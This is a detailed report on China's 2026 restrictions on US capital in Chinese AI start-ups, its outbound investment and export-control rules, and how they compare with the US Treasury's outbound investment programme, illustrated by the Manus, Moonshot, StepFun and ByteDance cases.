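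A company that ignored the NDRC in April could not be sure that another agency would treat its listing application favourably a few months later, even though none of this makes refusing American money a formal condition of listing. The NDRC was also reportedly keeping two of Manus's founders in China at the time. A start-up that had other investors would risk a great deal by taking American money against the NDRC's wishes.

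### A funding round with two foreign funds

Suppose a Beijing AI company has received the guidance and wants to raise $500 million by selling 5% of its shares, valuing the company at $10 billion including the new money. Fund A, a venture firm in California, offers $100 million. Fund B, managed from Singapore, also offers $100 million. Of Fund B's money, $40 million comes from American pension funds and university endowments, and the rest comes from investors in Asia and the Gulf. Chinese companies investing their own money provide the other $300 million.

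Fund A is the easy case. The company must turn it down or get explicit approval, even though the fund would own only 1% of the shares. (Fund A would also have to check whether American rules allow the investment.)

Whether Fund B's investment needs approval depends on what "US origin" means. If regulators look at who manages the fund, Fund B is Singaporean and needs no approval. If they trace the money, 40% of it is American, and the company would have to seek approval for the whole $100 million or ask Fund B to set up a separate vehicle without its American investors. The company could not easily accept only the other 60%, because Fund B invests as a single body. Regulators might also set a threshold for the American share, and Fund B would not need approval if it were 50%.

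The reported wording favours tracing the money, since a fund's "origin" most naturally means where its capital comes from. The reported purpose weighs against that reading. Bloomberg's sources said the aim was to stop US investors from taking stakes in sensitive sectors, but a pension fund that has put money into Fund B normally cannot vote the company's shares or see its confidential plans. The wording may also be a journalist's paraphrase of an official's remarks in Chinese. If so, little can be inferred from its exact words.

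The choice would affect many non-American funds too, because so much of China's venture money has come from American pensions and endowments. In the example, 1% of the company would need approval if regulators looked at the manager, and 2% if they traced the money, although American capital would be behind only 1.4%. Tracing could also take several steps, since Fund B's investors might include a London fund that raised money in New York.

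| Event in the example | What the reported instructions require |
|---|---|
| Fund A buys new shares | The company refuses unless the government explicitly approves |
| Fund B buys new shares | Unclear |
| The Chinese companies buy new shares with their own money | No approval |
| Fund A keeps shares from an earlier round | Apparently nothing, since Bloomberg did not mention forced sales |
| An employee sells existing shares to Fund A | Unclear, because Bloomberg mentioned such a limit only for ByteDance |
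| Fund A makes a loan that later converts into shares | Unclear, because "capital" could include a loan |

Even for Fund A, the company would not know from Bloomberg's report how to get approval. The NDRC seems the obvious place to apply, but Bloomberg did not say which agency grants approval, what an application must contain or how officials would judge it. No minimum investment or penalty is known. The security review, by contrast, has published stages and time limits.

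The lack of a deadline for officials to respond may matter most, because funding rounds close within weeks or months. If officials have not answered by then, the company has to leave Fund A out to avoid delaying its other investors. The government could keep American money out this way without ever refusing approval.

An appeal would also be difficult. If officials gave the guidance in a meeting, the company might have nothing in writing to challenge. Fund A would be in an even weaker position, since the officials had never addressed it. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company might turn Fund B away too, even if regulators never meant to include it.

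### Official statements since April

The NDRC's statement of 22 May is still the closest thing to an official answer. It denied a general ban on foreign money but did not deny the narrower approval requirement. Deng reported that the spokesperson, Li Chao, was answering a question specifically about US capital. Li's denial also depended on the word "required", and an official could argue that this word does not cover informal guidance.

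MLex's *China denies plans to restrict US investment in AI startups* (2026) presents Li's statement as a denial of the reported restrictions, although Li never directly mentioned them in the published quotations. People's Daily's *China never barred tech firms from accepting foreign investment* (2026), a version of the remarks on a Chinese government website, adds that China would "properly manage risks" while continuing to apply the Foreign Investment Law. That wording does not rule out restrictions on particular investments.

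At a meeting on 10 September, the NDRC told American business groups and more than 60 US companies that foreign companies, including American ones, were welcome to expand in China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. companies welcome to expand in China* (2026). The invitation was to businesses already operating there. The NDRC can encourage an American manufacturer to build another factory in China and, without contradiction, discourage an American fund from buying part of an AI developer.

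No agency had published a formal rule on US capital by early December 2026, so what is known about the instructions still comes from Bloomberg's reporting. The best evidence of their effects is what the three companies did next.

### StepFun's investors

StepFun was the first of the three to complete a large round after the guidance. In May it raised nearly $2.5 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). The named investors, none of them American, included four Chinese hardware companies (Huaqin, Longcheer, OmniVision and ZTE) and Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which the Hong Kong government owns.

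That fits the guidance but is weak evidence that the guidance changed anything, because StepFun's earlier rounds looked similar. 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026) lists the main backers of both.

| Round | Amount | Named investors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | 5Y Capital, Qiming Venture Partners, Tencent, Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment |
| January 2026 | More than 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) | 5Y Capital, Huaqin, Xiamen ITG, Tencent |
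| May 2026 | Nearly $2.5 billion | Huaqin, Longcheer, OmniVision, ZTE, Hong Kong Investment Corporation |

The lists are incomplete, so an American fund could have held a small part of any round. Two Chinese venture firms, 5Y Capital and Qiming, appear among the earlier backers but not among those named in May. Venture firms often manage money for foreign investors, so the same question applies to them as to Fund B. It does not apply to a manufacturer investing its own profits.

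The change also has a good commercial explanation. StepFun specialises in putting its models into phones and cars, and 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026) reports that more than 42 million devices already use them. Companies that make phones and camera sensors are natural investors in such a business, regardless of the NDRC's position on American funds.

StepFun had already moved its ownership onshore in April. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was preparing to apply for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion, nearly five times the amount it had raised the month before.

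### Moonshot's rounds and planned listing

Moonshot had been seeking $1 billion before the guidance and raised far more after it. By June it had completed a $2 billion round and held more than 10 billion yuan in cash, according to 节点财经. It then released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and investors offered it still more money.

In late July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026) reported that Moonshot had raised another $3.5 billion, above its target of $1 billion to $2 billion. The valuation was US$35 billion; the headline gives it in Singapore dollars. A week earlier, Jiang's *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026) had put it at $30 billion. In August, Moonshot reportedly opened a final private round at a $50 billion valuation, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI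 reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026).

Moonshot raised at least $5.5 billion in the months around and after the guidance, so having to refuse American money did not leave it short of funds. The reports on these rounds do not show whether American funds took part with approval, asked and were refused, or stayed away. High demand makes the absence of Americans harder to notice, because a company with more willing investors than it needs can leave some out without explaining why.

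In May, Moonshot told its existing shareholders that it would begin dismantling its red-chip structure to prepare for a Hong Kong listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). KrASIA's *Moonshot AI plans IPO revamp* reported that foreign investors could remain through a planned joint venture. Caixin Global put the offshore investment involved at $2.2 billion and expected the restructuring to take six to 12 months.

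This suggests that regulators had not told Moonshot to remove every foreign shareholder. To stay, any American shareholders would probably have to exchange shares in an offshore parent for a stake in a Chinese company. It is unclear whether that exchange would need approval, because the reported guidance does not distinguish between a new investment and an existing one that is formally restructured. The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing* also raised the question of whether Moonshot would have to convert its dollar funding rounds into yuan equivalents, which could alter Western investors' rights.

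By September Moonshot was considering a $5 billion listing, with Western banks among the arrangers, according to *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026). The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot had filed a confidential application, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Banks that arrange a listing mainly find buyers for the shares, so their involvement does not mean that the Chinese government has approved American shareholders.

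The guidance would be much harder to apply to a public listing than to a private round. Moonshot can choose the large investors that commit to buying shares beforehand, but it cannot choose who buys them on the exchange once trading starts. Regulators have presumably accepted that some Americans will own shares this way, or they would not let the company list in Hong Kong. A prospectus would normally name the investors from earlier private rounds, which would show whether any American funds had joined since April.

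### ByteDance's share buyback

In November 2026, ByteDance was planning to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors at a valuation of about $400 billion, according to The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation*. The maximum would be about 1.5% of the company. A buyback avoids the question of approval for new US investment because ByteDance itself acquires the shares. It also lets American holders sell without having to find a buyer the Chinese government would accept.

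The buyback would be a convenient way to let investors sell their shares if the limits on secondary sales are in force. But ByteDance had also bought back shares a year earlier, before regulators reportedly decided on those limits, so it may have been continuing an existing practice.

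## How Beijing is restricting the departure of companies and technology

Besides requiring approval for American investment in Chinese AI companies, the Chinese government tightened its control in 2026 over companies, engineers and technology leaving the country. The cabinet issued regulations on outbound investment, the securities regulator discouraged offshore holding structures, and two ministries drafted a long addition to the list of technologies that require permission to export. Start-ups also received much less formal warnings.

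### The warnings to start-ups

The public warnings against leaving China came from state media and researchers at official institutes. No Chinese agency has published a notice telling AI start-ups to stay. Global Times, for example, complained that Manus had "cut ties" with China, and the researcher Zhou Mi worried that other companies might copy it. A founder could tell from these statements that the authorities objected to the move to Singapore as well as to the American buyer.

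The Fudan Development Institute, a policy institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, also criticised Manus for "bathing-style" expansion abroad, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Guangdong magazine South Wind Window whose title begins "No getting away now". "Bathing-style" describes a company that develops its technology in China, washes off its Chinese origins through a Singapore shell company and sells itself to an American giant.

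There is much less evidence of private warnings or of limits on founders' travel. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* mentions "expanded travel restrictions on top AI researchers at private firms" in 2026, but names no agency, company or date. In the only well-reported case, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao were told in March not to leave China during the review. That instruction was part of an inquiry into one deal, so it does not show that other founders need permission to travel. It may still have frightened them, because having a headquarters in Singapore had not protected Manus's founders once they were back in Beijing.

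State media meanwhile continued to say that companies were welcome to expand abroad. *China's overseas investment regulation acclaimed* (Zhong, China Daily, 2026) reported that business leaders expected the new outbound regulations to increase China's openness and protect its companies overseas. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) quoted a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying in October that the government's support for companies operating across borders "remains unchanged".

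Beijing can warn companies against leaving and still welcome their expansion if they add business abroad while keeping their headquarters and research at home. The battery maker CATL is expanding this way with a factory in Hungary, which Caixin used to illustrate an article on the outbound regulations. Manus, by contrast, emptied its Chinese offices and blocked Chinese visitors from its website. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the authorities prefer to keep intellectual property and research in China and sell access and operations abroad, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

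Newspaper commentary binds nobody. The other three measures can stop a transaction, though only the first is a complete set of rules in force.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who decides | Main sanction | Would it have caught Manus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound investment regulations | In force since 1 July | NDRC and MOFCOM | Fines of up to 10% of the deal's value; a ban on investing abroad for up to three years | Probably |
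| Limits on red-chip listings | Regulatory practice, without a published ban | China Securities Regulatory Commission | No Hong Kong listing | No |
| Export list | Draft, with a registration duty in force since 16 October | MOFCOM, with the science ministry | Refusal of a licence; criminal liability for illegal exports | Possibly, when it moved to Singapore |

### The outbound investment regulations

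The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the outbound investment regulations on 17 April 2026, according to Reed Smith's *China strengthens oversight of overseas investment with new regulations on outbound investment* (2026). Premier Li Qiang signed them as Order No. 837 on 5 May. The government published all 34 articles on 1 June, and they took effect on 1 July. Some reports give the wrong starting date. The Next Web wrote that the rules applied immediately, and China Money Network wrote that they had applied since 1 June.

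The government was already planning the regulations before Meta made its offer for Manus. Xinhua's official questions and answers on the regulations (2026) trace them to the State Council's legislative plan for 2025 and describe three rounds of consultation with more than 100 public bodies. The cabinet approved them ten days before the NDRC's order against Manus, although The Next Web describes them as writing down the method that the NDRC had used in that case. The Manus sale may still have added urgency. Caixin named it in June as one of the triggers, and CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls, lists it as background alongside the Dutch government's seizure of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

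#### What they cover

The regulations apply to investors inside China, who now expressly include resident individuals as well as companies. They define outbound investment as directly or indirectly contributing assets or rights, or providing finance or guarantees, to gain ownership, control or management of a business or asset abroad. A founder in Beijing who gives software to a new Singapore company in return for its shares would seem to fit the definition, even if no money crosses the border.

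According to the official questions and answers, the regulations require investors to complete whatever approvals, filings and reports the existing rules demand. Han Kun explains that the order leaves in place the NDRC's 2017 rules, MOFCOM's 2014 rules and the foreign exchange rules. A routine investment may therefore still need only a filing. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* overstates the requirement when it reports that everything the regulations cover needs government approval.

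The more important change is a security review for outbound investment. According to Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026), the NDRC and MOFCOM lead it jointly, as they do the review of inbound investment. The outbound review covers investments that may affect national security and any later transfer or disposal of the assets and rights the investor acquired.

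Those last words could have covered the sale of Manus. In April, the NDRC had to read the word "indirectly" broadly to treat the purchase of an offshore company as foreign investment in China. Under the new regulations, officials could review the sellers' side of the deal instead. If a founder's shares in a Cayman or Singapore company count as a Chinese investor's holding abroad, selling them to Meta is a disposal that the authorities can review without having to show that any of the business was still in Beijing.

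The argument for applying the regulations is weakest on whether the founders still counted as investors inside China, since they had moved to Singapore months before the sale. Han Kun warns that companies held in Singapore by people with Chinese passports may fall within the regulations even if the owners settled there years ago. If so, the founders were covered, because all three were still Chinese citizens. If only current residence counts, the authorities might have had to rely on the earlier transfer of the business, or on any shareholders who had invested from the mainland.

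The regulations may also have applied to the buyback of Manus. In July, after they took effect, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG were negotiating to buy the company back. If any of them had used a mainland company to buy Manus's offshore shares, that purchase would have been an outbound investment.

#### Staff and training

The regulations prohibit companies from using staff postings or technical training to transfer controlled technology and related data, according to *从「出海经营」到「全球治理」* (2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. Postings and training can transfer technology even if no files are sent. For example, a Beijing developer could post ten engineers to its Singapore affiliate to teach local staff how its agent divides up a task, and the local staff could then write their own version. China Money Network expects the regulations to lead to extra approvals for joint ventures, licensing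 agreements and shared research projects.

This prohibition covers only technology that China already controls under its export rules. When Manus moved more than 40 technical staff to Singapore in mid-2025, the export list did not include AI agents, so the prohibition would probably not have stopped them. Allen & Gledhill's *China issues new unified outbound investment regulations* (2026) notes that the regulations bring together security review, export controls and data transfer rules. Adding technologies to the export list therefore also widens the limits on staff and training. It is less clear how the prohibition would apply to an engineer who resigns in Beijing and takes a job in Singapore, since no employer has sent that person abroad.

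#### Penalties

Order No. 837 includes fines, unlike the rules on inbound security review. Han Kun counts these quantified penalties among its main departures from the older ministry rules, along with powers to hold the people behind a corporate structure responsible. Refusing to comply with an order can bring a fine of up to 10% of the deal's value, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and the employees involved can face personal fines and possibly criminal charges. Zhong Lun adds that an offender can lose the right to invest abroad for up to three years.

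The foundation's estimate of a possible $250 million fine in the Manus case is doubtful, as is its suggestion that the authorities could apply the rules retroactively. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told reporters that the regulations mainly target Chinese companies and investors, according to China Money Network. Meta was a foreign buyer, so a fine would more naturally fall on the sellers. Meta had also begun undoing the purchase before the regulations took effect.

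The Chinese government can also act against foreign organisations that break off normal dealings with Chinese investors or discriminate against them. It can restrict their investment and trade in China and refuse their people entry. Officials call these measures defensive and aim them at cases like Nexperia, in which China objects to a foreign government's treatment of a Chinese owner.

### The limits on red-chip listings

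China's securities regulator, the CSRC, can refuse to clear a company's listing in Hong Kong, though it cannot stop the founder from registering the company in the Cayman Islands. As Withers points out, the 2023 filing rules still allow these offshore-registered companies, known as red chips. However, the CSRC has changed how it applies the rules.

In March 2026 the CSRC confirmed that it had asked some applicants to dismantle their red-chip structures before continuing with their applications. It did so in comments on their filings or through informal "one-to-one guidance", citing concerns about ownership transparency and regulatory risk. Only one red chip was reportedly cleared to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, against about 20 in a comparable period of 2025. Part of that fall could reflect companies that responded to this pressure by restructuring or waiting instead of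 applying.

StepFun gave up its offshore structure in April, although The Next Web still described it as considering such a move when the outbound regulations came out in June. Moonshot's similar restructuring was likely to take at least six months, so StepFun had probably done most of the work before Bloomberg revealed the guidance on American capital. StepFun's wish to list its shares is therefore a better explanation for the change than the guidance.

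StepFun has not published each step of its restructuring. For the simple chain described earlier, with Company A in the Cayman Islands, Company B in Hong Kong and Company C in Beijing, a typical dismantling would go like this:

1. The shareholders of Company A choose whether to sell out or to exchange their shares for a stake in Company C. A fund with 10% of Company A would normally receive about 10% of Company C.
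2. Company B transfers its shares in Company C to those shareholders, and the Chinese authorities register the new owners.
3. Company C applies to list its own shares in Hong Kong. Bankers call these H-shares, meaning shares in a mainland company that trade there.
4. The owners close Companies A and B once nothing depends on them.

Afterwards, a foreign buyer that wants control has to buy shares in a Chinese company. That purchase would clearly be foreign investment in China, so the argument over look-through review would not arise. The company also can't easily move its headquarters to Singapore, because it no longer has a foreign parent that can take over the business.

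Companies with real operations abroad, foreign owners or offshore capital from earlier funding rounds may still be able to defend a red-chip structure, according to Withers. The commission describes its approach as case by case, so an applicant cannot know beforehand how much business abroad is enough. In response, some investors have begun since 2025 to write contracts that provide for a red-chip listing, an H-share listing or a listing on a mainland exchange, depending on what regulators permit.

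These limits would not have stopped Meta's acquisition, because the CSRC can enforce them only by withholding clearance for a listing, and Manus's owners sold the company instead of listing it. The limits matter to Manus now because it has reportedly considered listing in Hong Kong and would have to restructure first.

### The draft export list of 16 October

The export list, which has existed since 2001, bans the export of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones. On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) counts 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

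The scale is unusual, though MOFCOM calls this routine management. The previous revision, in July 2025, added one technology, changed one and removed three, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

#### Models

The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class of data. It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI. Exporting a model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would require a licence.

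Large models can also become restricted because of their size or quality. The core technology of a model would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
- it ranks among the top ten in the world in certain assessments.

荣 names three Chinese models above the parameter threshold: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the threshold but ranks in the top ten.

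However, the list does not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek has published V4-Pro's weights, so the draft would have little effect on that model. 荣 expects the same for the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, but not for ERNIE 5.0, which is closed. A company could avoid the licence by releasing its model to everyone, which spreads the technology much further than a private sale. The exemption does not help much with a takeover, because the buyer also gets unpublished code, training methods and the people who understand them.

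#### Agents

The draft would ban exports of high-performing agents that are mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. For other agents, 荣 reports that three kinds of technology would need a licence if they reach any one of the following levels.

| Agent technology | Level at which it would need a licence |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the splitting and a 90% success rate on the steps |
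| Coordinating several agents | Runs at least 60 at once, in no more than twice the time one agent takes, with 85% consistency |
| Using tools | Supports at least 200 outside tools, chooses the right one 90% of the time and combines three or more with 90% success |

These levels are less demanding than they look. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes all 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time (0.9^20), assuming a failure in one step does not affect the others. An agent could therefore need an export licence and still fail most long tasks, unless it can notice and repair its mistakes.

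The percentages also depend on which tasks are tested. An agent might complete 95% of the steps in booking a trip but 70% of those in auditing a company's accounts. To tell whether the agent required a licence, the developer would need to know which tasks the ministry meant.

The export list might have covered the transfer of Manus's software from Beijing to Singapore, but it is unclear whether it would have covered Meta's purchase of the company months later. Manus plans tasks, divides them into steps and uses outside tools, which is the kind of technology the draft describes. It is not known whether the mid-2025 version reached the draft's thresholds. If it did, the founders would have needed a licence to transfer the software, and the outbound regulations would also have barred them from passing on the same knowledge by posting staff abroad. According to 荣, the outbound regulations control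 what people do, while the export list sets the standard for which technologies count.

#### What companies could still sell abroad

MOFCOM says the central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an app, website, software subscription or API (a connection through which programs send requests to a model) does not receive the technology itself, so the controls do not cover those services. They also do not cover small versions of models that run on a customer's device.

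Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. If the Chinese developer uses its own cloud, the export could qualify for easier treatment, including an automatic licence. Yicai Global lists similar treatment for exports involving open-source AI, data centres built and run abroad by Chinese companies, overseas chip production, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards.

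Under the draft rules, Manus could have stayed in Beijing and sold subscriptions to Americans without an export licence. The rules would make it easier for Chinese companies to serve foreign customers from home, but would not give them access to the American models and capital that probably drew Manus abroad.

#### The current status

The public had until 15 November to comment. No final list appears to have been published by early December, so the 40 prohibitions and licence requirements are still proposals.

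Part of the announcement has applied since 16 October. Exporters of the listed technologies must register on MOFCOM's online system when they transfer ownership abroad or license the technology for use there, or when a foreign entity gains ownership or actual control of it. The requirement also covers transfers that had begun but not finished by that date.

Unlike a licence, registration requires the exporter only to inform the ministry, not to get its permission. But MOFCOM would learn of a deal like Meta's before the buyer had paid, notice the authorities did not have in December 2025. Ting Peng, a partner at BZW Law Firm, thinks the duty extends well beyond ordinary technology transfers to cross-border investments and corporate deals, according to China Money Network (2026). Neither Yicai Global nor EconoTimes mentions a penalty for failing to register.

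### Vague rules and lost markets

Critics object most to how much the draft leaves for the authorities to decide later. It does not identify the assessments that determine whether a model is in the world's top ten. A developer could also fall under the controls without changing anything, if its model moved from eleventh one month to ninth the next. Researchers at major Chinese laboratories have asked for guidance on whether they may train or run models on foreign-owned servers abroad, a person briefed on the matter told Reuters, according to EconoTimes. The answer matters to them because American controls keep the most advanced chips out of China.

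The outbound regulations also give Chinese officials discretion that worries the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada argues that the rules are deliberately vague, because cautious companies will ask for permission even where no rule requires it. That prediction is reasonable whether or not officials intended the vagueness. A start-up planning a foreign office now has to consider two security reviews, a draft export list and informal guidance that it may know only from the press.

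James Zimmerman, chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, was less alarmed. He said companies should assess how the outbound regulations affect them, but that it was too early to expect a major change in their relations with Chinese partners, China Money Network reported. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics also stressed that in most cases export control does not mean an export ban.

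Critics also worry that China will lose foreign customers and partners. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, expects the outbound regulations to limit Europe's access to Chinese AI expertise and has urged European countries to work with other technology powers instead. The export list puts only some foreign customers at risk, because it does not restrict online services. China is most likely to lose banks, hospitals and governments that want to run a powerful closed model on their own computers so that their data never reaches a Chinese company. They would have to wait for a licence, and could choose an American model or a free Chinese one to avoid the delay.

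The authorities had considered going further. In July, Reuters reported that they had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The October draft did not restrict online access, so it spared the companies' main foreign business, which suggests that the ministries took the commercial cost seriously.

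The government replies that the revision is routine, targets no country and leaves the vast majority of AI technologies free to export. MOFCOM also defends it on safety grounds, listing "ensuring that AI remains under human control" as one of the aims in a statement quoted in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) adds that China will protect its core technologies and remain committed to openness.

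The safety argument fits some entries well, such as the ban on exporting tools that write malicious code, but it explains much less of the rest of the list. Methods for making advanced solar cells pose no obvious danger, but Chinese companies lead the world in them. The previous revision followed the same pattern. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, took the new battery entries as a sign that China believed it led that field. Cui Fan, the professor who has advised MOFCOM, gave Global Times a commercial reason too, saying that regular updates help prevent others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

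## How China's controls compare with US limits on investment in Chinese AI

American funds that want to invest in Chinese AI also face limits at home. Since 2 January 2025, the US Treasury's Outbound Investment Security Program has banned some American investments in Chinese technology and required investors to notify the Treasury of others. A California fund could therefore get Beijing's approval to buy shares in Moonshot and still break American law by buying them.

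The programme restricts investment, but the Treasury worries mostly about the non-financial benefits that come with it. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the rule and the reasons for it, lists "intangible benefits" of American investment, including higher standing, help with management, and introductions to skilled staff and other investors. This argument is stronger than one about money would be, because China's leading developers had little trouble raising funds in 2026.

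### Who the American rule covers

The US rule places its duties on the investor. It applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised in the United States, and anyone physically in the country. An American parent company must also report certain investments by the foreign companies it controls, and take all reasonable steps to stop them from making banned ones. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve a deal that would be illegal for an American investor, but can avoid a violation by staying out of the decision. These details come from *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*, an unofficial copy of the regulation in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

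The US limits apply only if the company receiving the money works in a listed technology and has a connection to China, Hong Kong or Macau. A company has such a connection if it is registered, headquartered or mainly managed there, or if Chinese citizens, companies and government bodies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese citizens who live abroad count toward that half unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents.

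Another test covers offshore holding companies. It applies to a foreign company with a stake in a Chinese business that does the listed work, if that business accounts for more than half of the foreign company's revenue, profit, capital spending or operating costs. In the simple chain described earlier, Company A in the Cayman Islands would meet this test because Company C in Beijing employs all the engineers.

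The rule covers share purchases, joint ventures, and loans that give the lender a share of profits or a right to appoint directors. It also covers loans that convert into shares, and the later conversion may count as a second transaction.

### The limits for AI models

The US rule either bans an AI investment or only requires notice, depending on what the Chinese company's system is for and how much computing power was used to train it.

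| Consequence for the American investor | Purpose of the AI system | Calculations used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or intended for such use | More than 10²⁵, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notice | Designed for those uses among others, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | More than 10²³ |
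| Neither | Anything else | 10²³ or fewer |

A system needs to meet only one of the tests in a given row of the table. If the Chinese company is on certain US sanctions or military lists, the Treasury also bans investments that would otherwise require only notice.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 model, from July 2025, shows how the computing test works. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters in use at each step, times the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in the training data. K2 used 32 billion parameters at a time and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. An American investor in Moonshot would have had to notify the Treasury, but K2's training would not have triggered the ban unless it had taken about 3.4 times as much computation. Moonshot has since released the much larger Kimi K3, so an investor would need to know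 how the company trained that model too.

Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is covered. A notice is due within 30 days after the deal closes, and the Treasury may respond with only an acknowledgement. According to *US Outbound Investment Security Program* (2024), a guide from the law firm Nixon Peabody, investors cannot submit a deal for clearance or get an advisory opinion. They can ask the Treasury to exempt a deal in the national interest, but this does not get them a ruling on whether the deal is covered.

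#### Exceptions

Several common investments are exempt. Americans can buy shares that trade on a stock exchange in any country, and shares in US-registered mutual funds and index funds. They can also invest up to $2 million in a private fund as passive investors, or more if the fund promises by contract not to use their money for covered deals. These exemptions don't apply if the investor gets rights over the Chinese company beyond a minority shareholder's ordinary protections. Employees of Chinese companies may accept shares as pay.

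An American may also buy out all the Chinese owners of a company if the US limits no longer cover the company afterwards. This exception became relevant when Meta bought Manus.

#### Penalties

The maximum civil fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Someone who deliberately breaks the rule can face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force an investor to give up a prohibited investment.

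The Treasury has used these powers sparingly. It received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), and announced its first fine on 7 October 2026. *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a republished Treasury release, reports that Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, failed to report an investment by a Chinese fund it controlled. The fund had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fine was below the $250,000 limit but more than twice the investment, which is severe for a failure to report and shows that small deals can also be penalised.

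### The inquiry into Benchmark

Amidi's fund invested in April 2025, the same month Benchmark led the $75 million round in Manus. On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the new rule covered its investment and, if not, why. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury. Several large law firms had told Benchmark it did not need to, on two grounds.

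#### The argument that Manus was only a wrapper

The lawyers' first reason was that Manus did not develop its own AI models. They considered it a "wrapper", a product built around other companies' models.

The rule supports this argument for much of what Manus does. The rule defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that runs on someone else's model. But under a note to the rule, such software counts only if the company itself designs or substantially modifies the underlying model. Manus sent requests to Anthropic's Claude without changing it, so its use of Claude did not make it a developer under the rule.

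The Qwen models are a problem for Benchmark's lawyers because Manus had fine-tuned them (trained them further), which can be a substantial modification. The rule exempts companies that fine-tune an outside model strictly for internal, non-commercial use, but Manus was selling subscriptions.

Whether Manus passed the notice threshold of 10²³ calculations depends on whether Alibaba's original training counts along with the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone would almost certainly have taken far fewer calculations. With Alibaba's training included, even a small model could exceed the threshold. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family, its main open models when Manus launched, on up to 18 trillion tokens. The method used to estimate Kimi K2's training gives roughly 8 × 10²³ calculations for the Qwen2.5 version with about 7 billion parameters.

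The threshold does not specify whether the original training counts. The exemption for internal fine-tuning suggests that it does, because otherwise very few companies that fine-tune models would need an exemption from the computing tests. The wrapper argument was therefore reasonable but far from certain. If it failed, the likely result was a duty to notify, since a Qwen model of that generation would probably have been below the 10²⁵ level for a ban.

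Semafor raised a different objection, that Manus might advance AI without training models, since its co-founder had described "emergent capabilities" in the agent. That is a good policy reason to look at companies like Manus, but it does not help decide the Benchmark case because the rule does not depend on whether a company's work advances the field.

#### The argument that Manus was not Chinese

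The second ground was that Manus was not technically based in China. Its parent company was in the Cayman Islands, it had employees in several countries, and it stored its data outside China on servers run by Western companies.

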